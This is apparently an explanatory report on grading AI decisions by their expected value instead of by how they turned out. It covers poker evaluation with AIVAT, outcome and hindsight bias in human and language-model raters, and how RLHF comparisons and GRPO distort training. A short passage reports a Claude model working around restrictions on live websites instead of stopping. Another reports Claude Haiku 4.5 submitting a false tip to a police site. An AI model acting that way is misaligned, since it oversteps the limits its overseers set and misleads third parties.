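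Burch and colleagues illustrate the method with a hand of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in 1 chip and gets a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round of betting follows. A player whose private card matches the shared card in rank wins. Otherwise, the higher private card wins.

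The program holds a queen and its opponent a king. Both check, meaning they decline to bet. The shared card is a jack. The program checks again, the opponent bets 4 chips, and the program calls and loses 5 chips in all.

The opponent couldn't see the program's card and would have acted the same way whatever it was. With the other jack, the program would have won 5, and with the other king it would have tied. For illustration, say that its strategy produces these same checks and this call 20% of the time with the jack, 30% with either queen and 20% with the king. The weights happen to add up to 1, so the base value is:

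0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −2

This step has already removed the luck of the program's own card. The table works through the rest of the hand with invented value estimates, in chips:

| Event | Estimated value before | Estimated value after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent gets a king | −0.1 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Program checks | −0.8 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Opponent checks | −0.9 | −0.6 | none |
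| Shared card is a jack | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Program checks | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Opponent bets | −0.5 | −1.5 | none |
| Program calls | −1.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |

The corrections add up to 1.2, so the program scores −0.8 for a hand in which it lost 5 chips. The jack was slightly lucky for the program, because a king would have given the opponent a pair, so the method subtracts that luck from the score.

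The evaluator doesn't know the opponent's strategy and so can't correct for the opponent's moves. Those moves account for the whole difference between the final score of −0.8 and the program's expected score of −0.1 before the deal. If the evaluator knew both strategies and had perfect value estimates, every hand would score −0.1, and one hand would be enough to measure that expected score.

Burch and colleagues prove that each correction averages zero for any fixed set of value estimates, so the method gives the right answer in the long run. They add that players therefore can't raise their expected score by changing their play to suit the method, which is valuable when scoring AI systems.

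How much noise AIVAT removes depends on its estimates. When two copies of a near-perfect Leduc program played each other, with estimates based on that program's own play, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a single hand by 99.8%. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the estimates fit less well and the cut was 75%. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT with a rough set of estimates reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 8.1, while MIVAT reduced it only to 21.3. With a standard deviation about a third as large, evaluators need about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

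### Matches against professionals

Matches with human players show why this saving matters. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by a margin poker players consider huge, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant. The organisers had already tried to reduce luck by pairing the professionals in separate rooms and dealing the same cards in both, with the sides swapped. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes this as only a modest improvement. The method resembles asking two forecasters the same questions, but the players' choices soon make the two games differ.

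Schmid also reports a 2016 match between 33 professionals and DeepStack, a program he helped to build. Researchers measure poker results per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet). Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 in actual chips and 486 ± 40 after AIVAT's corrections. The corrections barely changed the average but reduced the margin of error by a factor of 5.5. Without them, the same reduction would have taken about 30 times as many hands. Eleven players finished all 3,000 of their hands, and by the adjusted scores DeepStack was significantly better than ten of them.

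With Pluribus, which played 10,000 hands at tables with five human professionals, the correction reversed the result. The figures come from Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, who also tried other corrections on the same hands:

| Method | Pluribus's result per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won or lost | −70 | 88 |
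| MIVAT with an older way of estimating values | −98 | 85 |
| AIVAT, using Pluribus's own strategy | +48 | 25 |

Pluribus lost money, but by less than one standard error, so the loss was hardly evidence that it was the weaker player. Its adjusted score of +48 is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is fairly good evidence that it was the stronger player. A player with a true edge of 48 would need about 134,000 hands for its unadjusted winnings to reach two standard errors above zero.

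Pluribus's developers could use its strategy to correct for luck, but the public data don't include that strategy, so anyone else can correct only for the cards. That correction, shown in the middle row, barely reduces the noise and leaves Pluribus with a loss. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the developers' conclusion from the published hands.

Researchers now use AIVAT to test language models. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models written advice from poker experts, suited to the situation at each turn, and tested them against GTO Wizard, a strong poker program. GPT-5.5 lost 132 ± 25 per hand without the advice and 57 ± 21 with it. The score doesn't show what a model is doing wrong. Li and colleagues mention a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 misread its cards and mistook a strong hand for a worthless one, which an evaluator would learn only by reading the model's reasoning.

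### Fixing the value estimate in advance

The proof that AIVAT works for any set of value estimates assumes that the estimates don't depend on the results. Suppose 45 of 100 shipments of B sail in clear weather, when 40 were expected to, and let g be the evaluator's guess of B's value in clear weather. The average luck from the weather is 0.45g − 0.40g = 0.05g. If the shipments earned 2.2 on average, subtracting this luck gives an adjusted average of 1.9 when g is 6 and −0.8 when g is 60. An evaluator who picks g after seeing the weather can therefore produce almost any adjusted average.

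If an evaluator guesses only one value, an absurd guess would also make the scores very noisy, which would reveal the trick. Kim and Sandholm show that an evaluator who can choose many values can avoid this noise. They had a computer choose a separate value for every situation that arose or could have arisen in the Pluribus hands. They used MIVAT because they didn't have Pluribus's strategy.

When Kim and Sandholm chose the values to make the scores as steady as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 per hand, although poker players consider even 100 immense. The players can't all have won, since they were playing for each other's money. Kim and Sandholm then chose values to support a particular conclusion. For each player, they found one set that "proved" the player was winning and another that "proved" the opposite, with less than one chance in 10⁶⁰ that luck could explain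 either result.

Kim and Sandholm know of no published evaluation in which anyone cheated this way, and they don't dispute the result for Pluribus. They advise fixing the value estimates before seeing the data. An evaluator with only one data set can get much the same protection by splitting it. In a later experiment, Kim and Sandholm divided the hands into ten parts and scored each part with estimates learned from the other nine.

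That experiment tested a way to reduce the noise further. Some value estimates are more certain than others, so Kim and Sandholm calculated how uncertain each hand's adjusted score was and gave the uncertain hands less weight. This cut the standard error from 99 to 75, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands for the same precision. But the 99 came from weighting their own estimates equally, which was noisier than counting chips. Compared with counting chips, which had a standard error of 88, the method needs about 27% fewer hands.

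Weighting also removes the guarantee that the long-run average is correct. If the uncertain hands tend to have large pots that one player usually wins, giving them less weight will understate that player's skill. Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias here at about 3 per hand, which is small compared with the standard error of 75.

### What the evaluator has to know

To subtract luck in this way, an evaluator needs to know the odds of at least some of the chance events and have a usable estimate of what each event was worth. A poor estimate of value makes the scores noisier, which more results will offset, but a mistake about the odds pushes every score in the same direction on average, however many results there are.

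In the shipping example, if the evaluator thinks clear weather has a 50% chance when it really has 40%, storms will look like worse luck than they are. With the original guess of 6, clear weather now counts as luck of +3 and a storm as −3. The adjusted scores for B then average 2.6 instead of 2, and adding more shipments doesn't remove the error.

The odds in a card game are known exactly, but the odds relevant to most advice have to be estimated. Decades of weather records might give a good estimate of the chance of storms on a trade route. No comparable record exists for whether a particular government will close a port, so an evaluator might do better to leave that luck in the score than to subtract a guess. The evaluator can also correct for the assistant's own randomness, as AIVAT does, if the developer can say how often the assistant would have given each piece of advice.

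Kim and Sandholm's warning applies to the odds as well as the values. An evaluator who estimates the likelihood of a port closure only after the port has closed can, perhaps unintentionally, make the loss look like either bad luck or bad judgment. Recording the odds when the assistant gives its advice is much safer.

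## What people and models do when they know the result

Recording the odds in advance stops an evaluator from revising them later, but it doesn't guarantee a fair grade. People who know the exact odds still rate a decision lower when it turns out badly. When people don't know the odds, they tend to overestimate how predictable the result was. Both habits are a problem for ex ante scoring, because evaluators often know the result by the time they grade.

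### One operation, two endings

The best-known case from Baron and Hershey concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Counting only length of life, this is a good decision. If survivors can expect 15 more years, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, compared with 10 without it.

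Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), where 0 meant that operating and not operating were equally good. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. The original 20 students rated both versions, with other cases in between. In two larger repeats, each person saw only one version. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, recruited people online. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave the case to 2,058 Americans as part of a much longer survey and asked them again a few weeks later.

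| Study | People | Stated risk of death (success version / failure version) | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 | 8% / 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | 8% / 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Toubia and colleagues, repeated | 2,058 | 8% / 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

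Toubia and colleagues gave the two versions different risks. People who read that the patient died also read that the operation kills only 2% of patients. The decision that ended in death was therefore the better one, with an average of 14.7 years of life instead of 13.8, but people still rated it lower. The lower risk should have raised their ratings, so the gap of 0.78 probably understates the bias. The original study doesn't have this mismatch.

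Aiyer and colleagues also made participants answer questions about the case, including one about the risk of death, before they could rate anything, so misreading the odds can't explain the gap. But none of these studies included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so the studies can't show whether success makes evaluators too generous, failure makes them too harsh, or both.

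Some people show the bias even though they reject it. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven still rated decisions higher, on average, when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successful decisions.

Aiyer and colleagues found much less agreement that outcomes are irrelevant. Only 44 of their roughly 700 participants said that the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count. Those 44 rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Most of the others said the outcome should count, but they said this after rating a decision whose result they knew, so some may have been defending that rating. Even so, a developer who asks people to "evaluate the decision" can't assume they will take this to mean ignoring the result.

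Hiring more intelligent evaluators probably wouldn't reduce outcome bias much. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that the bias is largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a case. Experience may help more, since Aiyer and colleagues mention research suggesting that senior doctors show less of the bias than junior ones.

### Bets on a roulette wheel

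People might take a patient's death as evidence about the physician, whatever the instructions say. To address this, Baron and Hershey told people in one experiment that other hospital staff performed the operation and that the physician had no say in who did. After a success, people still rated the decision higher, and they also predicted that the physician would be slightly more competent in future.

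Another experiment used simple gambles instead of surgery. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Participants could assume that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that he had no information they lacked. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The ratings also depended on the result of the rejected option. When he took the $200, people rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. An assistant that recommends shipment A could therefore be rated lower because B happened to pay, even though the trader received the 1 unit that A promised.

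People also use results to decide whom to trust with the next decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing card decks for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In some versions, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. So the student who lost both times had decided better than the student who won both times.

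Participants took the opposite view. After the wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Traders who decide whether to keep using an assistant after two shipments could easily make the same mistake.

Baron and Hershey suspect that knowing the result makes people attend to some arguments more than others, so that the risk of dying seems a stronger reason against surgery after a patient has died. They found some support for this when people rated each argument's importance, but only in some of the cases, so it explains at most part of the effect. Another likely cause is habit, because results are often a fair guide to how good a decision was when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and people may keep using them after being told everything relevant.

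### Floods that seem obvious afterwards

Outside a laboratory, evaluators rarely have exact odds, so hindsight bias can distort a grade as well. Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975 by giving people descriptions of events and asking how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked them to answer as people who didn't know would. They rated the reported outcome as more likely than uninformed people actually did. Knowing the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant.

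Negligence law depends on estimates of this kind. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group of people to act as officials deciding in advance whether a city should pay for an extra precaution against river flooding, and 24% thought it should. Another group acted as jurors after a flood had damaged someone's property. Given much the same evidence, 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution, and they gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been.

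Kamin and Rachlinski also had a judge warn another group of jurors about hindsight and ask them to consider other ways events might have turned out, but this made no significant difference. Hindsight bias might not account for the whole gap between officials and jurors, because the two groups had different roles and some jurors may have wanted to help the victim. But the higher probability estimates suggest that it accounts for a good part of the gap. If a court judged an AI company after an accident, the jurors would be in the same position.

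### Lucky escapes

A good result can also hide a bad decision. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley described a manager running an unmanned spacecraft mission who skips checks under time pressure. In one version, the mission succeeds without trouble. In another, a design flaw causes a fault after launch, and the mission survives only because the spacecraft happens to be in a favorable position relative to the sun. In a third, the same fault destroys the mission. Participants, who included NASA staff, rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure.

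A near miss should usually lower an evaluator's opinion, because it reveals a fault that a trouble-free mission would not. The participants seem to have treated the near miss as a success because nothing was lost.

Anthropic responded differently to some of its own near misses. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The damage alone gave little reason to do that, but the suspension makes sense if working around restrictions could do serious harm on another occasion.

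Harmless results may also take longer to be noticed. Fortune described one of these cases in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and the incident took two months to be detected and reported. The police called the delay unacceptable.

### What a rater is comparing

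Raters who compare two stretches of an AI system's behaviour can also be swayed by results, and developers have a further problem. A training algorithm must assume some rule by which raters choose, and it will draw the wrong lessons if they use another. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study three possible rules. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each rule gives a stretch of behaviour a number:

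- Reward collected is the sum of the rewards received along the way.
- Regret adds up, over all the steps, how far the expected value of the chosen action fell short of the best available one. Lower is better.
- Change in expected return is the reward collected, plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position.

The value of a position is the total reward someone can expect from there by acting as well as possible. Before the trader buys a shipment, that value is 2, the expected value of B. Afterwards it is 0, because nothing follows.

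| What happened | Reward collected | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A, earned 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| Chose B, earned 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 |
| Chose B, earned 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

Raters who compare regret will prefer B to A whether or not B paid. Raters who use either of the other rules will prefer A to a B that failed. The reason is a simple identity:

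change in expected return = luck − regret

Luck is 0 for A and still either +8 or −2 for B. Regret is therefore an ex ante measure, and change in expected return is the same measure with luck included.

Reward collected and change in expected return agree about the shipments because nothing happens after the sale. They differ when a clip of behaviour stops early. In the game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves away, so its position is worth 40. In one clip, it drives three moves towards the destination, which earns −3 and leaves it in a position worth 43. In another, it drives three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, which earns −2 and leaves it thirteen moves away, in a position worth 37. The second clip collects more reward, but its change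 in expected return is −5, compared with 0 for the first.

Training algorithms usually allow for some inconsistency by assuming that the chance of preferring one clip depends on the gap *d* between their numbers:

chance of preferring the clip that is better by *d* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A gap of 1 between two options gives a 73% chance that the rater picks the one that scores better. When a rater compares A with a failed B, the predicted choice is therefore A with a 73% chance if the algorithm is built on rewards, and B with a 73% chance if it is built on regret. If a rater who cares about good decisions picks the failed B, a reward-based algorithm will count that choice as evidence that earning nothing is better than earning 1.

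Most developers assume that raters compare the reward collected, but Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret predicted people's choices better. Building that assumption about regret into an algorithm also helped it learn what people wanted. Because their game involved no chance, they couldn't tell whether people were comparing regret or change in expected return, the distinction that matters for outcome bias.

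### Steering raters towards the decision

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get raters to use a particular rule instead of guessing which one they use. They taught people the vehicle game and its points, showed them pairs of short paths and asked them to choose between them. Each experiment compared people they had steered towards a rule with people they hadn't.

| Method | People per group | Moved choices towards reward collected? | Moved choices towards regret? |
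|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, then change games | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |
| Change the question, game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

Showing people the regret of each path worked even though nobody told them to use it. But this has little practical use, because a developer who can calculate regret doesn't need raters to judge it.

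Teaching is more realistic. Participants learned to calculate a path's number, practised with feedback, and then judged 50 pairs. Those who learned about regret made choices that fitted it better, and an algorithm trained on their choices more often learned to play nearly perfectly. When people learned the rule in one game and then judged another, with a spaceship and different rewards, the teaching no longer moved their choices towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the calculations had tired people. They also point out that the choices of people who weren't taught already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

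Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught regret through the formula for change in expected return because it is easier to learn and gives the same ranking when nothing is random. In a task with chance, the same lesson would encourage outcome bias by teaching raters to give credit for luck. The researchers didn't test taught raters in such a task, so we don't know whether teaching can get people to ignore how a gamble turned out.

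The easiest method is to change the question. The usual wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices depend slightly more on the reward collected. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made them depend slightly more on regret, but this second shift was small enough to be due to chance.

They then tried that question in a version of the game with random tunnels. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, with no extra penalty. Entering is a good gamble when the vehicle is far from its destination, because it will probably come out closer, but a bad one when it is already near. As with the shipments, the result can therefore be good or bad whether or not the decision was sensible.

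Asking about better decision-making again made no significant difference, shifting choices slightly towards regret on one measure and away from it on another. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret instead. With only ten people per group and several comparisons, this result could well be due to chance.

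These groups are too small to show that wording never matters, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think other phrasings might do better. But the obvious instruction, to judge the decision, didn't reliably get people to do so. Baron and Hershey gave the same instruction, with much the same result.

### Language models told the outcome

Developers increasingly use language models as evaluators. Hindsight bias is easy to test in these models because they can receive the same case many times without remembering their earlier answers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang told the models that one of the outcomes had happened, then asked them to set that aside and predict from the situation alone.

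A person with hindsight bias would give a higher figure the second time. Jhang ran the main test on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all four gave slightly lower figures on average. After allowing for chance, the drop was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. The models may have been overcorrecting, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause and notes that the situations are public, so the models could have seen them in training.

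When Jhang asked for the same prediction but left out the instruction to set the outcome aside, the estimates rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for Gemini Flash on its higher setting. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one also raised the hindsight estimates relative to the original predictions, by about 4.5 points for Gemini Flash on that setting. Jhang also mentions work by Matsuura and colleagues that found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. A model that passes one such test may therefore still be biased with a different prompt or task.

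Jhang's test also covers only one way a result can distort a grade. A model could estimate the odds perfectly and still mark down a decision because it turned out badly, as people did with the roulette wheel.

Toubia and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, each participant's answers to other parts of the survey and asked it to respond as that person would. These simulated people rated the physician's decision about equally after success and after death. This is weak evidence that the model lacks outcome bias, because nearly all of the ratings were close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The simulated people were also more favourable to medicine in general. In another question, only 4% of them refused a risky vaccine, compared with about 45% of the real participants. A fairer test would use a decision that the model considers borderline.

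### Keeping the result out of the grade

The safest remedy is to grade the decision before anyone involved in the grading knows the result. If the result is already known, someone else can prepare a record that stops at the moment of choice. Withholding the result is easier with a language model than with a person, because the developer can delete it from what the model reads. This can still fail if the model's training data included the event, or if later messages in the record reveal the result, such as an apology from the assistant that shows something went wrong.

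Hiding the result can deprive the evaluator of useful evidence when they don't know how carefully the assistant worked. An evaluator can keep most of the benefit of that evidence by recording a grade first and looking at the result afterwards. They could then change the grade only if the result leads them to a fact that the assistant knew or could have found, such as the notice that the port had closed, and not just because the shipment lost money. They would have to write down the fact that justified the change.

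Some evidence suggests that people stick to a grade they have already given. Baron and Hershey's participants gave identical ratings in 46% of the pairs that differed only in outcome, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. But they had already seen an outcome when they gave the first rating, so it may have been biased too. The method works only if the first grade comes before any result. Recording only the odds is a weaker safeguard because it prevents hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

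When the evaluator knows the result, it may help to imagine the opposite one. Kneer and Machery found that most people who read a lucky and an unlucky version of the same story together blamed the characters in both equally. Baron and Hershey's participants also saw both versions, but with other cases in between, and in 44% of pairs they rated the success higher. This suggests that the two versions need to be next to each other for the comparison to help, although the studies also differed in other ways. An evaluator grading a failed shipment could write a second version in which the ship arrived and check whether the grade would change.

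Side-by-side comparison could have the opposite effect in the usual training set-up, where a rater compares two different answers. If the rater sees a B that failed next to an A that paid 1, the results are the most noticeable difference, and seeing them together may lead the rater to pick the one that earned more. For the comparison to help, the rater should see either the same decision with different results or different decisions without results.

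Another option is to describe the decision-maker's reasons prominently before asking for a grade. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias in 2016 by drawing more attention to people's intentions. An evaluator could read the assistant's calculation of B's expected value just before grading its advice. This gives the assistant some influence over its own grade, so the evaluator should check the calculation against the stated odds.

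A developer can also measure how much knowing the result biases its evaluators. It could give the same decisions to two randomly chosen groups of evaluators, show the results to only one group, and compare the grades. If the informed group grades failed decisions half a point lower on average, then knowing the result lowers those grades by roughly that much. Because one group never sees the results, the test would also show whether evaluators are too hard on failures or too kind to successes, which none of the surgery studies could.

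## Whether the two standards train the same behaviour

If luck cancels out over thousands of grades, a developer can score results and still get an assistant that decides well on the information it has. Luck does cancel out in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, but not in some common training methods, several of which would teach the assistant to recommend shipment A.

### Why luck can average out

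The reason is a short identity:

average realized reward of an action, given the assistant's information = expected value of that action, given the same information

This is just what "expected value" means. It matters because a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, called a *policy gradient* method, changes the assistant in proportion to the reward:

update = reward × the direction that makes the chosen action more likely

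The direction depends only on what the assistant knew and chose before the result occurred. Averaging over chance therefore replaces the reward with its expected value and does not change the direction.

Suppose the assistant currently picks A and B equally often, and the algorithm adjusts the logarithm of its odds of picking B. Choosing B then raises that number by half the reward, and choosing A lowers it by half the reward. (A real algorithm would multiply both by a small step size.)

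| What happens | How often | Update from the realized reward | Update from the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Picks B, which pays 10 | 10% | +5 | +1 |
| Picks B, which pays 0 | 40% | 0 | +1 |
| Average | | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Both scores make B more likely at the same average rate, even though only one choice in ten pushes the assistant towards B when the developer uses realized rewards. The algorithm can also subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for that question, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which action the assistant chose.

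The identity gives the developer a good assistant only under some conditions:

- The reward is a number on the scale the developer cares about, and the update is proportional to it.
- Chance events turn out as often in training as they will in use.
- Nothing about the result reaches the assistant before it chooses.
- The assistant keeps trying each action for long enough. B pays nothing ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so an algorithm that takes large steps could abandon B before it ever pays.

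Developers can easily break the second condition by dropping results. Han and colleagues' system discarded about 36% of questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time. This does no harm if the discarded questions resemble the rest, but they may not. For example, "Will the port reopen before July?" can resolve as yes in May but can't resolve as no until July, so a developer who trains in May on questions that have already resolved would see only ports that reopened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem in its test set by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

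### When raters compare results

The usual way to train a reward model uses comparisons instead of numbers, which breaks the first condition. Raters who compare one result from each shipment will choose A 80% of the time. The usual formula for inconsistent raters then gives the gap by which A's reward exceeds B's:

0.8 = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), so gap = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The reward model therefore learns that A is better by 1.39 (ln 4), when B is really better by 1. Collecting more comparisons makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. The estimate also doesn't depend on the size of B's payment. If B paid 1,000 instead of 10, its expected value would be 200, but the reward model would still score A higher by the same amount.

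*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this as a case of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Here the hidden context is whether B happened to pay. The paper proves that standard preference learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Expected value also depends on how much an option wins by, which the Borda count ignores.

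Their example involves differences between people instead of luck. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out, even though it is extremely valuable to the rest.

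They also tested the theory on a simulated set of options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth exactly its number, and an option at or above 0.8 had an equal chance of being worth twice its number or nothing. The option numbered 1 has the highest expected value, but its Borda count is only about 0.55, compared with 0.9 for a safe option just below 0.8. The rewards the model learned closely followed the Borda count.

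Comparisons give the right ranking when luck affects every option in the same way. Suppose shipment C earns 9 with probability 0.2 and loses 1 otherwise. Its expected value is only 1, and luck raises the result by 8 or lowers it by 2, just as it does for B. If the two shipments succeed or fail independently, B beats C 84% of the time, so the reward model correctly prefers B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result under a mild extra condition. The result doesn't apply to A and B because A involves no luck.

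A better algorithm can't fix the problem, because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information. If B yielded 4 instead of 10, its expected value would be 0.8 and A would be the better choice. Raters would still prefer A 80% of the time, so the data would look the same whichever shipment was better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover expected values from comparisons alone.

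Asking raters for numerical scores works better. If they score the results as 10, 0 and 1, a model fitted by least squares gives B a reward of 2 and A a reward of 1. But this requires raters to score in proportion to value, which is hard on a five-point scale. If they give 5 to a payment of 10, 3 to a payment of 1 and 2 to no payment, B averages 2.6 and A gets 3, so A again gets the higher reward.

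As another remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of values for each answer, then penalizing answers with a wide range. When they tried this with a chatbot, on prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one 13% of the time, down from 25%. Applied to the shipments, this remedy would make things worse, because B has the wide range.

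### When the algorithm rescales rewards

Developers who collect numerical rewards can still lose the benefit if the training algorithm rescales them. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular algorithm for training models that reason before answering. The assistant writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm gives each one a score:

score = (reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

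Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble because the standard deviation depends on the result. Suppose a group has one answer that recommends A and one that recommends B, and the developer scores both against the same voyage. If B pays, the rewards are 1 and 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If B doesn't pay, they are 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

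| Score for recommending B | B pays (20%) | B doesn't pay (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dividing | +4.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| After dividing | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |

Dividing by the standard deviation turns numerical rewards back into a comparison. A small loss counts as much as a large win, so the algorithm pushes the assistant towards A. A real event happens only once, so every forecast of it shares the same result. If each answer in a large group instead faced a separate, independent voyage, the standard deviation would be nearly the same every time, and dividing by it would do little harm.

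The same thing happens with the earlier forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 for an event with a 70% chance. Under the Brier score, the overconfident forecast of 0.9 averages −0.02 relative to the mean of a group containing both forecasts before the division, and +0.4 after it.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) measured the damage as calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the answer was yes. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true chance of a yes. They then trained a very simple model to state a probability between 1% and 99%, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They repeated the experiment with a language model, which had to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell.

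| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, simulated / gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% / 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% / 68% |
| PPO, an older algorithm | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% / 67% |

On the simulated questions, GRPO taught the model to say 1% whenever the true chance was below 50% and 99% whenever it was above, but removing one division from the algorithm fixed this.

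Once most forecasts in a group are above 50%, their rewards differ much more when the answer is no than when it is yes, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. GRPO therefore divides the penalties for overconfidence by a larger number than the gains from it. This makes the forecasts more extreme, which in turn increases the imbalance.

A developer who looked only at the accuracy column could miss the problem. Accuracy measures only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, so it hardly changed, but decisions can change a great deal. For example, a model that turns every chance below 50% into 1% would value shipment B at 0.1 and recommend A.

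Turtel and colleagues saw the same pattern with real events. After training with ordinary GRPO and no other safeguards, 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 8%. But that version sometimes produced gibberish or switched from English to Chinese, so they had to add penalties for both.

GRPO doesn't always visibly harm calibration. Han and colleagues used it for eight days of training on live questions, and calibration improved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also used it, and the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. If these runs included the division, they may have been too short for the resulting bias to show. Bereket and Leskovec found that the bias is small while a model's forecasts still vary widely and grows as they converge.

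### How much noise results add

Training on realized outcomes can be slow even when the algorithm handles them correctly. In the first table of this section, updates from realized rewards have a variance of about 2.6, compared with 0.6 for updates from expected values. A developer training on realized rewards would therefore need between four and five times as many choices to estimate the right direction for the update equally well.

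Judging forecasts by their outcomes can be much noisier. An evaluator needs (2 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 400 comparable events to tell a 50% chance from a 55% chance at two standard errors, but would need only one if they could look up the true probability.

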